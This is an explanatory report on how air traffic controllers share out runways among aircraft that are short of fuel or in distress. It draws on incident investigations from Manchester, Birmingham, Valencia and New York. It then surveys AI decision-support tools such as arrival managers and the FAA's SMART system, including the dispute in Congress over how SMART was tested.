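# AI decision support in air traffic control: sharing out runways when aircraft are short of fuel or in distress

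## How are runways and fuel reserves managed in an emergency today?

In air traffic control, licensed controllers on the ground give aircraft instructions that keep them apart and bring them in order to and from runways. The service is under most strain when a thunderstorm, a blocked runway or a computer failure cuts landing capacity while dozens of aircraft are already on their way. Most can wait or land elsewhere, but a few may be short of fuel, or have a failed engine or a passenger with a heart attack. A controller then has to decide which aircraft lands first.

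Controllers already use decision support, which is software that predicts or recommends while a person decides, for parts of this work. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the prospect of a more ambitious program, called an "adviser" here, that recommends a landing order or a diversion to another airport when several aircraft need the same runway at once. No air traffic service appears to use an adviser to rank emergencies, so this section describes how people manage the job now, when runway time and fuel are both short.

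### Who decides what on one arrival

As a jet nears the end of a two-hour flight, an en route controller at a radar screen in a regional centre manages the block of airspace it is crossing. This controller starts the jet's descent and, if there is a queue, slows it down or sends it into a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped circuit over a fixed point. Some tens of miles from the airport, an approach controller takes over and merges streams of aircraft from several directions into a single line. Most of the landing sequence, the order and times in which aircraft are to land, is decided at this stage. For the last few miles, a tower controller handles the jet, watching the runway and either clearing the crew to land or telling them to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

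*Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order for controllers, requires a controller to remove any potential conflict with other traffic in their care before handing over an aircraft. Controllers must also get agreement from the neighbouring controller before an aircraft enters the next area. A late change to the landing order therefore requires several conversations, some with people who are busy with the same storm.

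The traffic manager usually works further ahead, balancing demand and capacity across an airport or region without directing individual aircraft. If 50 flights are due in an hour and the runway can take 30, a traffic manager can keep some on the ground at their departure airports or have controllers space them out en route. Holding flights on the ground is no longer an option for aircraft already close to the airport.

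The captain decides whether to wait, divert or declare an emergency. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency whose standards countries write into their own rules. Its *Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) requires the captain to make sure throughout the flight that enough fuel remains to reach a safe airport and land with a fixed reserve untouched. The airline holds what ICAO calls operational control, which it may delegate only to the captain and, where its approved system uses one, to a flight dispatcher. Dispatchers are ground staff who help to plan the flight, follow its progress and can propose another airport.

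The controller, crew and dispatcher each have only part of the information. The controller sees the traffic but not how much fuel each aircraft has, the crew knows its own fuel but sees only part of the queue, and the dispatcher may know that the obvious alternate airport has no free stands. A controller can tell a crew that the wait will be 40 minutes, but the crew decides whether to accept it.

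### Why a runway is scarce

A runway normally takes one landing at a time, and controllers must keep a minimum distance or time, called separation, between aircraft. FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets it at five nautical miles for most en route traffic and typically three near an airport (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). On the last ten miles of the approach it can fall to 2.5 if, among other conditions, landing aircraft spend an average of 50 seconds or less on the runway and the tower can see the turn-offs. *Separation Standards*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, gives three and 2.5 miles as ICAO's minimums too. At a steady 140 knots over the ground, a normal approach speed for an airliner, gaps of 2.5 miles allow 56 landings an hour and gaps of three miles allow 47.

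Every wing leaves a pair of spinning vortices behind it, known as wake turbulence, which can roll a smaller aircraft that follows too closely. The required gap therefore depends on which type of aircraft is following which. SKYbrary's *Mitigation of Wake Turbulence Hazard* lists ICAO's distances: four miles for a heavy jet behind another heavy, five for a medium jet such as a Boeing 737 behind a heavy, and eight for a light aircraft behind an Airbus A380. For a heavy jet behind an A380, Europe and the United States require six miles, while ICAO requires five.

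Because the gap required between two aircraft depends on which one lands first, the landing order changes how much runway time a group uses. For example, two heavy and two medium jets might have to land at least three miles apart, with larger gaps where wake turbulence requires them. If they alternate, starting with a heavy jet, the gaps are five, three and five miles, or 13 in total. If both medium jets land first, the gaps total ten miles. At 140 knots, that saves 77 seconds, roughly enough time for one more landing.

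Weather can reduce the number of landings a runway can handle. In a 30-knot headwind, aircraft take longer to cover the same three-mile gaps, so only about 37 can land an hour instead of 47. A change in wind direction can force an airport to turn its traffic round and land it from the other end of the runway. A strong crosswind can make a runway unusable for some aircraft even though it is officially open. Go-arounds also reduce capacity, because an aircraft that abandons its landing needs a second place in the sequence.

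### The layers of fuel

Airliners cannot refuel in flight, as some military aircraft can, or pass fuel to one another. When one aircraft has plenty of fuel and another has little, the controller decides how to divide the delay between them, and each burns fuel while it waits.

How many minutes of delay a crew can accept depends largely on how much fuel the airline loaded before departure. ICAO divides that fuel into categories. The right-hand column below applies them to the two-hour flight, using invented but plausible figures and assuming for simplicity that the jet burns fuel at a constant rate.

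| Layer | ICAO minimum for a jet | Example, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trip fuel | Take-off to landing at the destination | 120 |
| Contingency fuel | 5% of trip fuel, and never less than five minutes of holding | 6 |
| Destination alternate fuel | A missed approach, then the flight to another airport and a landing there | 30 |
| Final reserve fuel | 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airport | 30 |

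Airlines also load fuel for taxiing and, where the other layers would not cover it, for an engine failure or a loss of cabin pressure. The captain may add more. National regulators can let an airline vary most of the layers if it shows that safety stays equivalent, but ICAO's list of permitted variations does not include final reserve fuel, the one layer that should still be in the tanks after every landing.

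If all goes to plan, the example jet arrives with 66 minutes of fuel. It can hold for six minutes and still reach its alternate airport with the final reserve intact. After that, the crew must either divert or give up the alternate and use the 30 minutes of fuel set aside for reaching it to wait at the destination. Waiting is reasonable if the runway is sure to be available but dangerous otherwise, and the choice soon becomes irreversible. In good weather, and with separate runways at the destination, ICAO lets an airline plan without an alternate and carry 15 minutes of holding fuel instead, so the same jet would arrive with only 51 minutes of fuel.

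### From a question about delay to "MAYDAY FUEL"

As the fuel margin shrinks, the crew must keep the controller informed through three successive steps. *In-Flight Fuel Management* (2018), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reproduces these steps from ICAO's fuel planning manual. The situation can resolve itself at any step.

When something unexpected means the aircraft may land at its destination with less than the final reserve plus the fuel to reach the alternate (60 minutes in one example), the pilot must first ask the controller how long the delay will be. This question has no set wording and is not a request for help. *Protecting Final Reserve Fuel and The Minimum Fuel Declaration* (2023), a notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), gives sample replies: a number of minutes, a number of holding patterns, an expected approach time, or a statement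 that the delay is not yet known, with the reason. The crew uses the answer to decide whether to divert.

The second step is for the pilot to declare "minimum fuel". Under ICAO's current standard, the pilot does this after committing to one airport and calculating that "any change to the existing clearance" there may mean landing with less than the final reserve. If nothing changes, the flight should still land with its 30-minute reserve, and ICAO states that this is not yet an emergency. In Europe, the controller must tell the pilot as soon as practicable what delay to expect, or that there is none. The UK CAA adds that controllers need not give the aircraft priority but must tell the pilot about any later increase in delay or distance, and can then expect the pilot to declare an emergency.

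American practice is similar, but the wording differs. The US definition, reproduced in FAA's *INFO 08004* (2022), describes an aircraft that can accept "little or no delay" on reaching its destination. It does not mention that the crew has committed to one airport, which is the most useful part of the ICAO version for a controller. FAA requires controllers to pass the information to the next facility and to watch for anything that might delay the flight, but its paragraph on minimum fuel does not require them to give the pilot a delay figure, as European rules do. ICAO's procedures also require the information to be passed on, so the practical difference is probably small.

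The third step is to declare "MAYDAY MAYDAY MAYDAY FUEL", as the crew of a Boeing 737 did before landing at Manchester in October 2025. A pilot must make this call when the aircraft will have less than its final reserve on landing at what ICAO calls "the nearest aerodrome where a safe landing can be made". A crew that would reach the planned destination with 20 minutes of fuel, but could land safely at a closer airport with 35, therefore does not yet meet the test and should be heading for the closer airport. An AI adviser would need data on which nearby airports are usable to distinguish this case from a fuel emergency.

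SKYbrary's *Fuel Emergencies* (2025) says that declaring a fuel emergency makes it explicit that priority is "both required and expected". It advises controllers to keep the aircraft high where possible, since jets burn less fuel there. Controllers should also avoid causing a delay or a missed approach, alert the airport's emergency services and clear the runway. Pilots should report how many minutes of fuel they have left, which the declaration alone does not convey. A crew expecting to land with 28 minutes of fuel may declare an emergency in the same words as a crew expecting to land with four.

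The declarations are also less reliable than the sequence suggests. EASA and the UK CAA both report, from mandatory incident reports, that pilots and controllers frequently misunderstand or misuse "minimum fuel". SKYbrary warns that crews are often reluctant to declare a fuel emergency, and advises controllers to ask directly whether the pilot wishes to declare one. Guidance on "pan-pan", the international call for an urgent situation short of distress, is not entirely consistent either. EASA does not want pilots to use it in place of "minimum fuel", while SKYbrary reminds controllers that a pan-pan call over low fuel is still valid and gets priority. Software that relied only on each flight's declared status would be subject to all of these problems.

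### What the rules leave to judgement

American controllers normally handle aircraft first come, first served, with exceptions. FAA gives an aircraft in distress the right of way over all other air traffic. Many other flights receive priority handling below that, including air ambulances, search and rescue aircraft and the president's aircraft. Flights that have already diverted also receive it, but only "if able". FAA acknowledges that traffic may limit what a controller can do for any of these flights. The most recent amendment to the order, FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), took effect in July and did not change these paragraphs. According to FAA's *Chapter 1. General*, a new edition follows on 24 December 2026.

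ICAO's procedures for controllers, reprinted in part in SKYbrary's *Coordination in respect of aircraft in state of emergency* (2022), likewise give priority to an aircraft "known or believed" to be in a state of emergency. FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies* similarly tells American controllers to treat a situation as an emergency if they think it is one, even when the pilot has used neither distress call. They may also depart from normal procedures and separation minima when this is necessary to help an aircraft that has declared an emergency. This makes the rules harder to write into software, because limits that are normally absolute can give way in the emergencies the software is meant to help with.

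Both ICAO and the FAA say emergencies vary too much for more exact procedures. ICAO therefore has staff use "their best judgement", and the FAA has controllers choose the course that seems most appropriate and stays closest to its manual. Before acting, an American controller needs only three pieces of information, which PointSixtyFive's *Section 2. Emergency Assistance* reproduces from the FAA order: the aircraft's identity and type, the nature of the emergency and what the pilot wants to do.

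This works well enough for a single aircraft in trouble, since everyone else moves aside. It is harder when the other aircraft cannot wait long either. Suppose five jets are waiting for one runway, with two minutes between landings and no other airport within reach. The fifth declares a fuel emergency and the controller moves it to the front, which delays each of the other four by two minutes. Two of those four had already declared minimum fuel and expected to land with 31 minutes in the tanks. They now expect 29, so their captains must declare emergencies as well. The controller has followed the rules correctly, but three aircraft are now in distress instead of one. All three have priority over ordinary traffic, and neither ICAO nor the FAA specifies how to rank them against one another.

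## What has gone wrong when flights short of fuel needed a runway?

In most of the fuel emergencies investigators have examined, the trouble began well before anyone had to choose a landing order, because a crew or a controller lacked a fact that someone else already had. The example of the five jets is simpler than these real cases, because the runway is open, every fuel figure is correct, and the controller only has to decide the order.

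### Manchester, 2025: a diversion refused by mistake

Ryanair flight FR3418, a Boeing 737 flown by Malta Air, a Ryanair group airline, left Pisa for Glasgow Prestwick on 3 October 2025 with 177 people on board. Storm Amy was crossing Scotland and northern England. The crew had loaded two tonnes of extra fuel, according to LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left*, and had picked Manchester as their preferred alternate because the forecast was better there. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published its report on 24 September 2026, and *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

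On the first approach to Prestwick, a windshear warning sounded at about 264 feet. Windshear is a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed when it has little height to recover. The captain applied power and climbed away. The crew held until another 737 of the same type landed, though its pilots reported losing 25 knots close to the ground. On the second approach, the warning sounded at about 50 feet. The crew had already told controllers that they would go straight to Manchester if another approach failed, so their request to do so was predictable, but Manchester refused it.

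The decision belonged to Airfield Control, the airport unit that tracks space on the ground. Under Manchester's procedures, the airport could take diversions whenever it had enough ground capacity. Airfield Control instead told air traffic control that the handling agent, the contractor that serves aircraft and passengers at the stand, could not accept the flight. The AAIB concluded that Manchester should have accepted the flight but could not establish how the refusal came about. LBC attributes the refusal to air traffic controllers, but in Haynes's more detailed account they were relaying the airport's answer. Manchester had already taken 19 diverted flights that day, so a report that it was full would have been easy to believe.

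The crew could have overruled the airport by declaring an emergency, which guarantees acceptance. The Greek news report *Πανικός σε πτήση* describes them discussing a Mayday to get into Manchester and agreeing that they did not yet meet the threshold. If they still expected to land safely somewhere with their final reserve intact, they were right. But this leaves a gap in the system, because an airport can turn away a crew that still has fuel to spare, and they gain a firm claim to the runway only after the spare fuel is gone.

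Glasgow was also reporting windshear, so the pilots asked for Edinburgh and waited five minutes to be accepted. The forecast they used had no windshear warning for Edinburgh, according to Dagens PS's *Ryanair-plan landade med nästan tomma tankar efter kommunikationsmiss*, though it noted that other aircraft had abandoned landings there. At 745 feet the pilots got a third warning and went around with 2,164 kg of fuel.

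The captain now had two bad options. Another approach at Edinburgh would probably preserve the final reserve if it worked, but a fourth windshear warning might leave too little fuel to go around again. Flying to Manchester would certainly use up most of the reserve, but would give a better chance of landing on the first attempt. The crew estimated they would arrive there with 500 to 700 kg, but when they entered Manchester into the flight computer, it predicted 300 kg. The captain declared a fuel emergency and headed south, and the 737 touched down with 363 kg.

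The final reserve for this flight was 1,101 kg, enough for 30 minutes at the planning rate. At that rate, the remaining 363 kg would last about 10 minutes. Headlines gave three minutes, because the aircraft had burned around 120 kg a minute during its earlier go-arounds. Both figures are correct, but the difference matters for any software that stores fuel as a number of minutes. A program using the 10-minute figure might calculate that the flight could wait for two or three other landings. In practice it had one approach, since the AAIB thought it unlikely that there was enough fuel for another go-around.

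Better information could have helped at several points, most of all after the second approach at Prestwick. Prestwick is slightly closer to Manchester than Edinburgh is, so if Manchester had accepted the aircraft immediately, it would have saved nearly all the fuel it burned on the Edinburgh detour. Someone only had to look up whether Manchester had room. Later, on the way south, the crew never considered Newcastle, which is about half as far from Edinburgh as Manchester is. Centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo* reports that the AAIB connected this with workload, stress and Manchester having been the preferred alternate since before take-off. A computer could easily list nearby airports with the current wind and expected landing fuel for each, which is hard for two pilots to work out in those conditions. The list would have changed the outcome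 only if the wind at Newcastle was fit for landing.

### Birmingham, 2023: the same mistake, then a second one

A very similar incident had happened less than two years earlier. On 21 December 2023 a Boeing 787 registered G-TUIB arrived near Manchester from Cancun with 301 people on board and joined a hold with seven aircraft ahead of it. The controller could not give the crew an expected approach time, because the queue was waiting for the wind to improve and nobody knew how long that would take. The crew had misread the forecast as showing that the wind would ease before they arrived, and had loaded about 15 minutes of extra fuel.

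The AAIB (2025) reconstructed the next 20 minutes and showed where the information went wrong. At 07:20 an air traffic control assistant at East Midlands, the flight's planned alternate, asked the airport's Airfield Operations unit what the airport could take. The unit said two aircraft of Boeing 737 size, and that anything more depended on the handling agent. When the 787's crew called at 07:28, the controller relied on that answer, and at 07:31 told them that the airport could not accept an aircraft of their size. At 07:36 the assistant spoke to a different office, the Centre Control Room, which allocates the parking stands, and learned that the airport could take a 787 after all.

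By then the crew had arranged to go to Birmingham, and at 07:37 they asked Manchester for clearance. The East Midlands controller tried to call them with the news at 07:40 but got no reply. A minute later the crew left for Birmingham with 4,100 kg of fuel.

The runway at East Midlands was much more closely aligned with the wind than the one at Birmingham, where the wind blew at about 40 degrees to the runway. Birmingham's entry in the official airport guide also includes a warning to pilots about windshear in strong winds. About a mile from touchdown, the crew got a windshear warning and went around with 2,700 kg of fuel left. They declared a fuel emergency, and the radar controller told them to expect to fly another 25 nautical miles before landing.

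This time the controllers had the information they needed. Birmingham had opened a second approach position, called Director, to cope with the traffic, and the radar controller sitting alongside passed on the Mayday. But the Director controller was already talking to another aircraft, HA-LZY, and kept it ahead of the 787, G-TUIB. HA-LZY then overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway and had to be brought back, which lengthened the 787's path. The 787 flew 53 miles between its go-around and landing, and the AAIB estimated that it burned about 400 kg of fuel over the additional distance. Birmingham's own investigation found that the controller had a heavy and complicated workload and missed a chance to put the 787 first while repositioning HA-LZY.

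The AAIB's figures allow a comparison of the two mistakes. The flight's final reserve was 1,911 kg, enough for 30 minutes at about 64 kg a minute. The East Midlands row below assumes that the 787 left the hold at 07:41, burned the amount of fuel its flight plan allowed and landed at the first attempt.

| | Fuel at landing | Minutes at the planning rate |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1,250 kg | 20 |
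| Birmingham without the additional distance | about 1,650 kg | 26 |
| Final reserve | 1,911 kg | 30 |
| East Midlands instead | about 2,790 kg | 44 |

A perfect landing order at Birmingham would have given the crew six more minutes, which could have been valuable if they had met windshear again, but it would not have restored the fuel reserve. A correct answer from East Midlands at 07:31 might have avoided the emergency, although the crew could have met windshear there too.

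East Midlands afterwards made the Centre Control Room responsible for telling controllers how many aircraft the airport can accept, and of what type. Requests for more or larger aircraft now go there too. Birmingham reminded its controllers to give an aircraft in an emergency an uninterrupted approach, rearranging other traffic if necessary, and to consider keeping the runway clear for it once it is committed to landing at Birmingham.

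These repairs were local, and eight months after the AAIB published its account in February 2025, Manchester turned away FR3418 after a similar muddle. National guidance came in February 2026, when the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft Diversions* (2026) told airports to accept diversions without delay wherever their infrastructure is designed for the aircraft. Under this guidance, lacking a contract with a handling agent is no longer a good reason to refuse, even if passengers then wait a long time on the ground, and an airport short of stands should consider closing a taxiway to park aircraft on it. The notice also asks airports to support all diversion requests, not only those that arise from emergencies, which would cover a request like FR3418's. It is a recommendation for now, but the Civil Aviation Authority plans to consult on writing these criteria into the licensing rules for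 airports.

### Valencia, 2012: everyone's alternate at once

On 26 July 2012 thunderstorms around Madrid diverted many flights to Valencia, roughly 300 kilometres to the east. Three Ryanair crews declared fuel emergencies on the way there. Press accounts disagree on how many other aircraft did the same, so the total was at least three.

The Irish Aviation Authority, which oversees Ryanair, reviewed the three flights later that year. They had held near Madrid for 50, 68 and 69 minutes. All three had taken off with more fuel than their flight plans required and left for Valencia with more than the minimum their plans gave for the diversion. But they had first held south-west of Madrid, on the far side from Valencia, which made the diversion longer. The weather was also worse than the crews had expected from the forecast. The authority found that controllers at Valencia were under significant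 pressure from the number of aircraft arriving.

Each crew could therefore follow its own plan correctly and still end up in an emergency. ICAO's minimum fuel for an alternate includes no time for a queue there, so waiting in one uses up any margin the crew has left and then the final reserve. If ten aircraft reach an alternate together and land two minutes apart, the tenth waits 18 minutes, and none of the crews can see the problem from the cockpit.

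The flights that diverted to Valencia had too little landing capacity within range of their remaining fuel. A program that sorted the arrivals there by fuel could have reduced the danger to the worst-placed flight by making others wait longer. Advice an hour earlier, while the aircraft were still holding near Madrid, could have helped more. Someone with a view of the whole region might have seen how many flights had named Valencia as their alternate, told some crews to leave the hold sooner and steered others towards different airports. That is closer to the traffic manager's job than to the approach controller's, and it would have required data on each flight's alternate and fuel. The Irish regulator made a more modest recommendation, that Ryanair review its fuel policy and consider new guidance for crews flying to busy airports in poor weather.

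### New York, 1990: an emergency nobody declared

The deadliest of these cases, the crash of Avianca flight 52, resulted partly from the wording of a few radio messages. The Boeing 707 from Medellín in Colombia reached the New York area on 25 January 1990 in bad weather and heavy traffic. Controllers held it three times, for a total of 77 minutes. It ran out of fuel after a missed approach at Kennedy Airport and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

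The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had never clearly told controllers that they had an emergency. During the third hold, when they were told to expect another delay, the first officer said that they needed "priority". When asked how long they could hold and what their alternate airport was, he replied that they could hold for about five minutes and could no longer reach Boston. The controller who handed the flight over to the approach unit passed on the five-minute limit, but he had not heard the remark about Boston, which showed that the crew had nowhere else to go.

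The approach controllers then treated flight 52 as an ordinary arrival. After the missed approach, the captain told the first officer to say they were in an emergency. The first officer told the controller that they would try again and were running out of fuel, then assured the captain he had passed the message on. The controller gave them a wide turn for a second approach and asked whether that was all right with their fuel. The first officer said he guessed so. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after the missed approach.

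The Safety Board centred its findings on the crew's fuel management and their failure to declare an emergency. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration's management of the traffic flow, and the lack of standard terms for minimum and emergency fuel that pilots and controllers everywhere would understand. ICAO introduced "minimum fuel" as an international term only in 2012. British procedures, which the AAIB quotes in its report on G-TUIB, now cover almost exactly the Avianca situation. When a pilot mentions being short of fuel without using the standard words, the controller must ask the direct question that SKYbrary recommends.

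Runway time was scarce that night, but controllers could have found a place for flight 52 if they had understood how short of fuel it was. An adviser that relied on declared status would have ranked it with the other flights, as the controllers did, but one that estimated fuel independently might have raised an alarm. Airlines already state fuel endurance on the standard ICAO flight plan form, but that part of the form normally stays on file and goes to controllers only on request, for example when an aircraft is missing. The 77 minutes that flight 52 spent in holds would have stood out against that figure even if its crew had said nothing.

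### Missing information and poor sequencing

Of the decisions in these four cases, the choice at Birmingham to leave HA-LZY in front is closest to the kind that decision-support software would advise on. The controller knew about the Mayday and had both aircraft under his control, so the failure was in sequencing rather than in passing on information. A better order existed, and software monitoring the traffic could have shown it to him while he was busy.

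The refusals at Manchester and East Midlands and the misunderstanding over Avianca 52 were all failures of information. A program that only computed a better order from the data available to controllers would not have helped FR3418 at Prestwick, because those data showed Manchester as closed to it. It might even have made the error harder to notice by producing a sensible-looking plan that left Manchester out. At Valencia, sequencing could have helped at the end, but by then the crews had already made the more important choices without knowing about one another.

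Wrong information can also directly produce a bad landing order. In June 2013, fog closed in on several airports in southern Australia, and a Virgin 737 bound for Adelaide diverted to Mildura, as did a Qantas jet. AVweb's *ATSB*, a news report on the preliminary findings of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the Virgin crew let the Qantas aircraft land first because they mistakenly believed it had less fuel. The Virgin crew then missed their first approach and had to land from the second in almost no visibility, with about 15 minutes of fuel left when the aircraft stopped. Giving way to the aircraft with less fuel is a sound rule that a program would probably apply too, so with the same wrong information it would have recommended the same order.

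Ordinary procedures can be enough, without software to work out the landing order, when the right information arrives in time. In July 2022 controllers at Perth told a Qantas crew that delays would be well beyond the published estimate. ATSB's *Fuel Mayday declaration involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZO, abeam Wave Rock, Western Australia* (2023) records that the crew lacked the fuel to hold that long, declared a fuel emergency, received priority and landed with the final reserve intact.

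An adviser meant to prevent such cases would therefore need current data from outside the control room, including the fuel on each aircraft, the parking space at each airport, and recent reports of go-arounds and windshear. Only some of this requires AI. At East Midlands, another office at the airport had the correct information about parking, and a shared, up-to-date list of free stands would have shown it to the controller before the 787 called.

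## What can AI do in air traffic control today?

Several kinds of software already advise on when aircraft should land and how they should get there, but none in service appears to rank emergencies. The arrival manager, an older kind of program, comes closest. It proposes a landing order, but people still handle emergencies. SMART, the most prominent new AI system in the United States, mainly plans traffic before flights take off. More ambitious programs give instructions directly to aircraft, but so far they work only in simulators.

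### Arrival managers

An arrival manager is a program that predicts when each inbound aircraft will reach the runway and proposes a landing order, with a time for each flight. Busy European airports have used these programs since the 1990s, and American en route centres have an equivalent. The controller typically sees a timeline that lists the flights in order and shows how many minutes each has to lose. The controller then decides whether to slow the aircraft down, give it a longer path or put it in a hold.

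The usual method is conventional scheduling, with no machine learning. The program starts from the order in which the flights would arrive if nobody intervened, then delays each one until it is far enough behind the one ahead. Some products also swap adjacent flights where that saves runway time, as in the earlier example with two heavy and two medium jets. The program generally freezes the order at some point before landing, because controllers could not work with a list that kept changing.

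In an emergency, a controller or traffic manager normally moves the flight to the top of the list by hand, and the program works out new times for everyone behind it. This saves work, but the person has already decided which aircraft goes first. The program has little basis for making that decision because it normally receives no fuel figures. In the earlier example of five jets, an arrival manager would correctly display two more minutes of delay for each of the four aircraft that gave way, but it would not show that the delay had turned two of them into emergencies.

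Adding a fuel figure to each line of that display is probably the most direct way to turn a system now in service into an adviser. The software change would be modest, but getting correct, up-to-date figures would be harder.

Controllers get less advice away from the approach. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that today's tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do about them. That is a fair description of en route control, though it overlooks arrival managers. Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, the closest system to automating a controller's decisions. It relies on rules of thumb rather than recent AI techniques and is not yet in operation.

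### SMART

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is the FAA's new planning tool. In June 2026 the FAA gave the contract to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company whose earlier product helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years and also covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre.

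SMART combines about 200 data streams. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) lists weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing among them. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, adds turbulence, winds and runway closures. Neither list mentions the fuel on each aircraft or the parking stands available at each airport, the information that was missing in several of the cases above.

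FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send scheduling suggestions to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to individual air traffic facilities. Local managers there decide whether to act on them, and controllers remain responsible for separation. This process is too slow for an aircraft with 15 minutes of fuel, and the FAA does not intend it for that. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* describes SMART's aim as coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety.

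SMART could still prevent some fuel emergencies indirectly, by providing the sort of early advice that might have helped the flights diverted to Valencia. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports a similar American example, which the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave to a House subcommittee on 1 December 2026. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport in Washington had to divert. Bedford said that SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm. However, even a perfect forecast would not have shown which of the 19 crews had the least fuel to spare.

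The results so far are small. SMART went into limited use on 21 September 2026 at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On 10 November, the FAA announced the tool's expansion to all 22 en route centres and said it had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The average time saved is an estimate, because nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route.

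Eighty gallons of jet fuel weighs about 240 kg. At the rate used to plan FR3418's final reserve, that would keep a 737 in the air for six or seven minutes, a useful margin in a landing queue. But if a planner finds the shorter route before departure, the airline can load less fuel, in which case the flight arrives with no more to spare.

### The dispute over testing and training

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend it. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* quotes him as saying that controllers had not been consulted on the design or trained on the system before airports adopted it. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. In a statement quoted in WWNO's *Aviation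 regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), it added that it therefore could not judge the effect on its members.

The airlines were much more closely involved, as Daleo (2026) points out in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*. Delta's chief executive, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, said his company was "actively engaged in the development process". Involving the airlines more closely than the union makes some sense for a tool that rearranges schedules and routes. It is harder to defend if local facilities have to act on the recommendations, because their staff will have to handle the resulting traffic.

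*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week after that report, Beyer helped to lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking the FAA to pause SMART. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), says that frontline safety staff had heard about the launch only days in advance or not at all. It also quotes airline industry officials who did not think the tool was ready to transform flight operations immediately.

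Many of the letter's questions would also apply to an adviser. The lawmakers asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage, and whether the FAA had skipped any safety reviews to meet the launch date. They asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, and whether staff could override one that their managers had accepted. They also asked which measurements would determine whether the planned 90-day evaluation had succeeded. Federal guidance treats AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which means it requires testing before use, independent review and operator training. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in that category.

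They set a deadline of 19 October. In the week after the letter, most Democrats on the House transportation committee also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that they wanted the office to examine the FAA's safety work on SMART and identify the numerical measures of its performance.

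The FAA went ahead with the national expansion 50 days into the planned 90. Ryan notes that its announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Three days later, a communications failure grounded flights across the country for nearly five hours. In Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford traces the failure to a contractor who tried to install a router on a faulty fibre-optic line and set off a flood of signals on a backup line. He does not attribute the failure to SMART.

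The episode still matters for an AI adviser. A network failure can leave many aircraft needing to land at once, and an adviser that depended on the same network could stop working just when controllers needed it.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that they criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked what backups the FAA had if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns about the speed of the launch. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

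Bedford gave a fuller reply at the hearing on 1 December. He said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because aviation companies and groups wanted to try it on routes outside the Washington area. He added that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that the project has its own safety officer. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, Bedford named none. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, argued that if SMART really left controllers' procedures alone, the aviation unions would be saying so, but they were saying the opposite.

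Keeping SMART separate from controllers' systems limits the harm it can do directly, but a bad recommendation could still send too many flights towards the same crowded airport. In the autumn, officials described SMART as making suggestions that local air traffic managers could accept or reject, but in December Bedford described it as a tool that helps airlines file better flight plans. It may do both, but the two uses affect different people, who would need different training.

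### NASA's runway assistant

Researchers at NASA have applied machine learning to choosing which runways an airport should use, and in which direction. Their assistant uses offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from records of past conditions, choices and results. This lets it learn which choices tend to work out well without experimenting on live traffic.

Such a tool could help with the consequences of a storm, for instance by recommending when to switch the direction of an airport's takeoffs and landings as the wind shifts. It would not recommend which aircraft should land before the switch. Historical records are also a poor guide to competing emergencies, because very few days have more than one emergency.

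### Two AI agents on a trainee controllers' course

Project Bluebird has gone further towards automating the controller's job. It is a partnership between NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Its researchers built a digital twin, a simulation of real airspace and traffic based on recorded data, and used it to give AI agents part of the test that NATS gives its new trainees.

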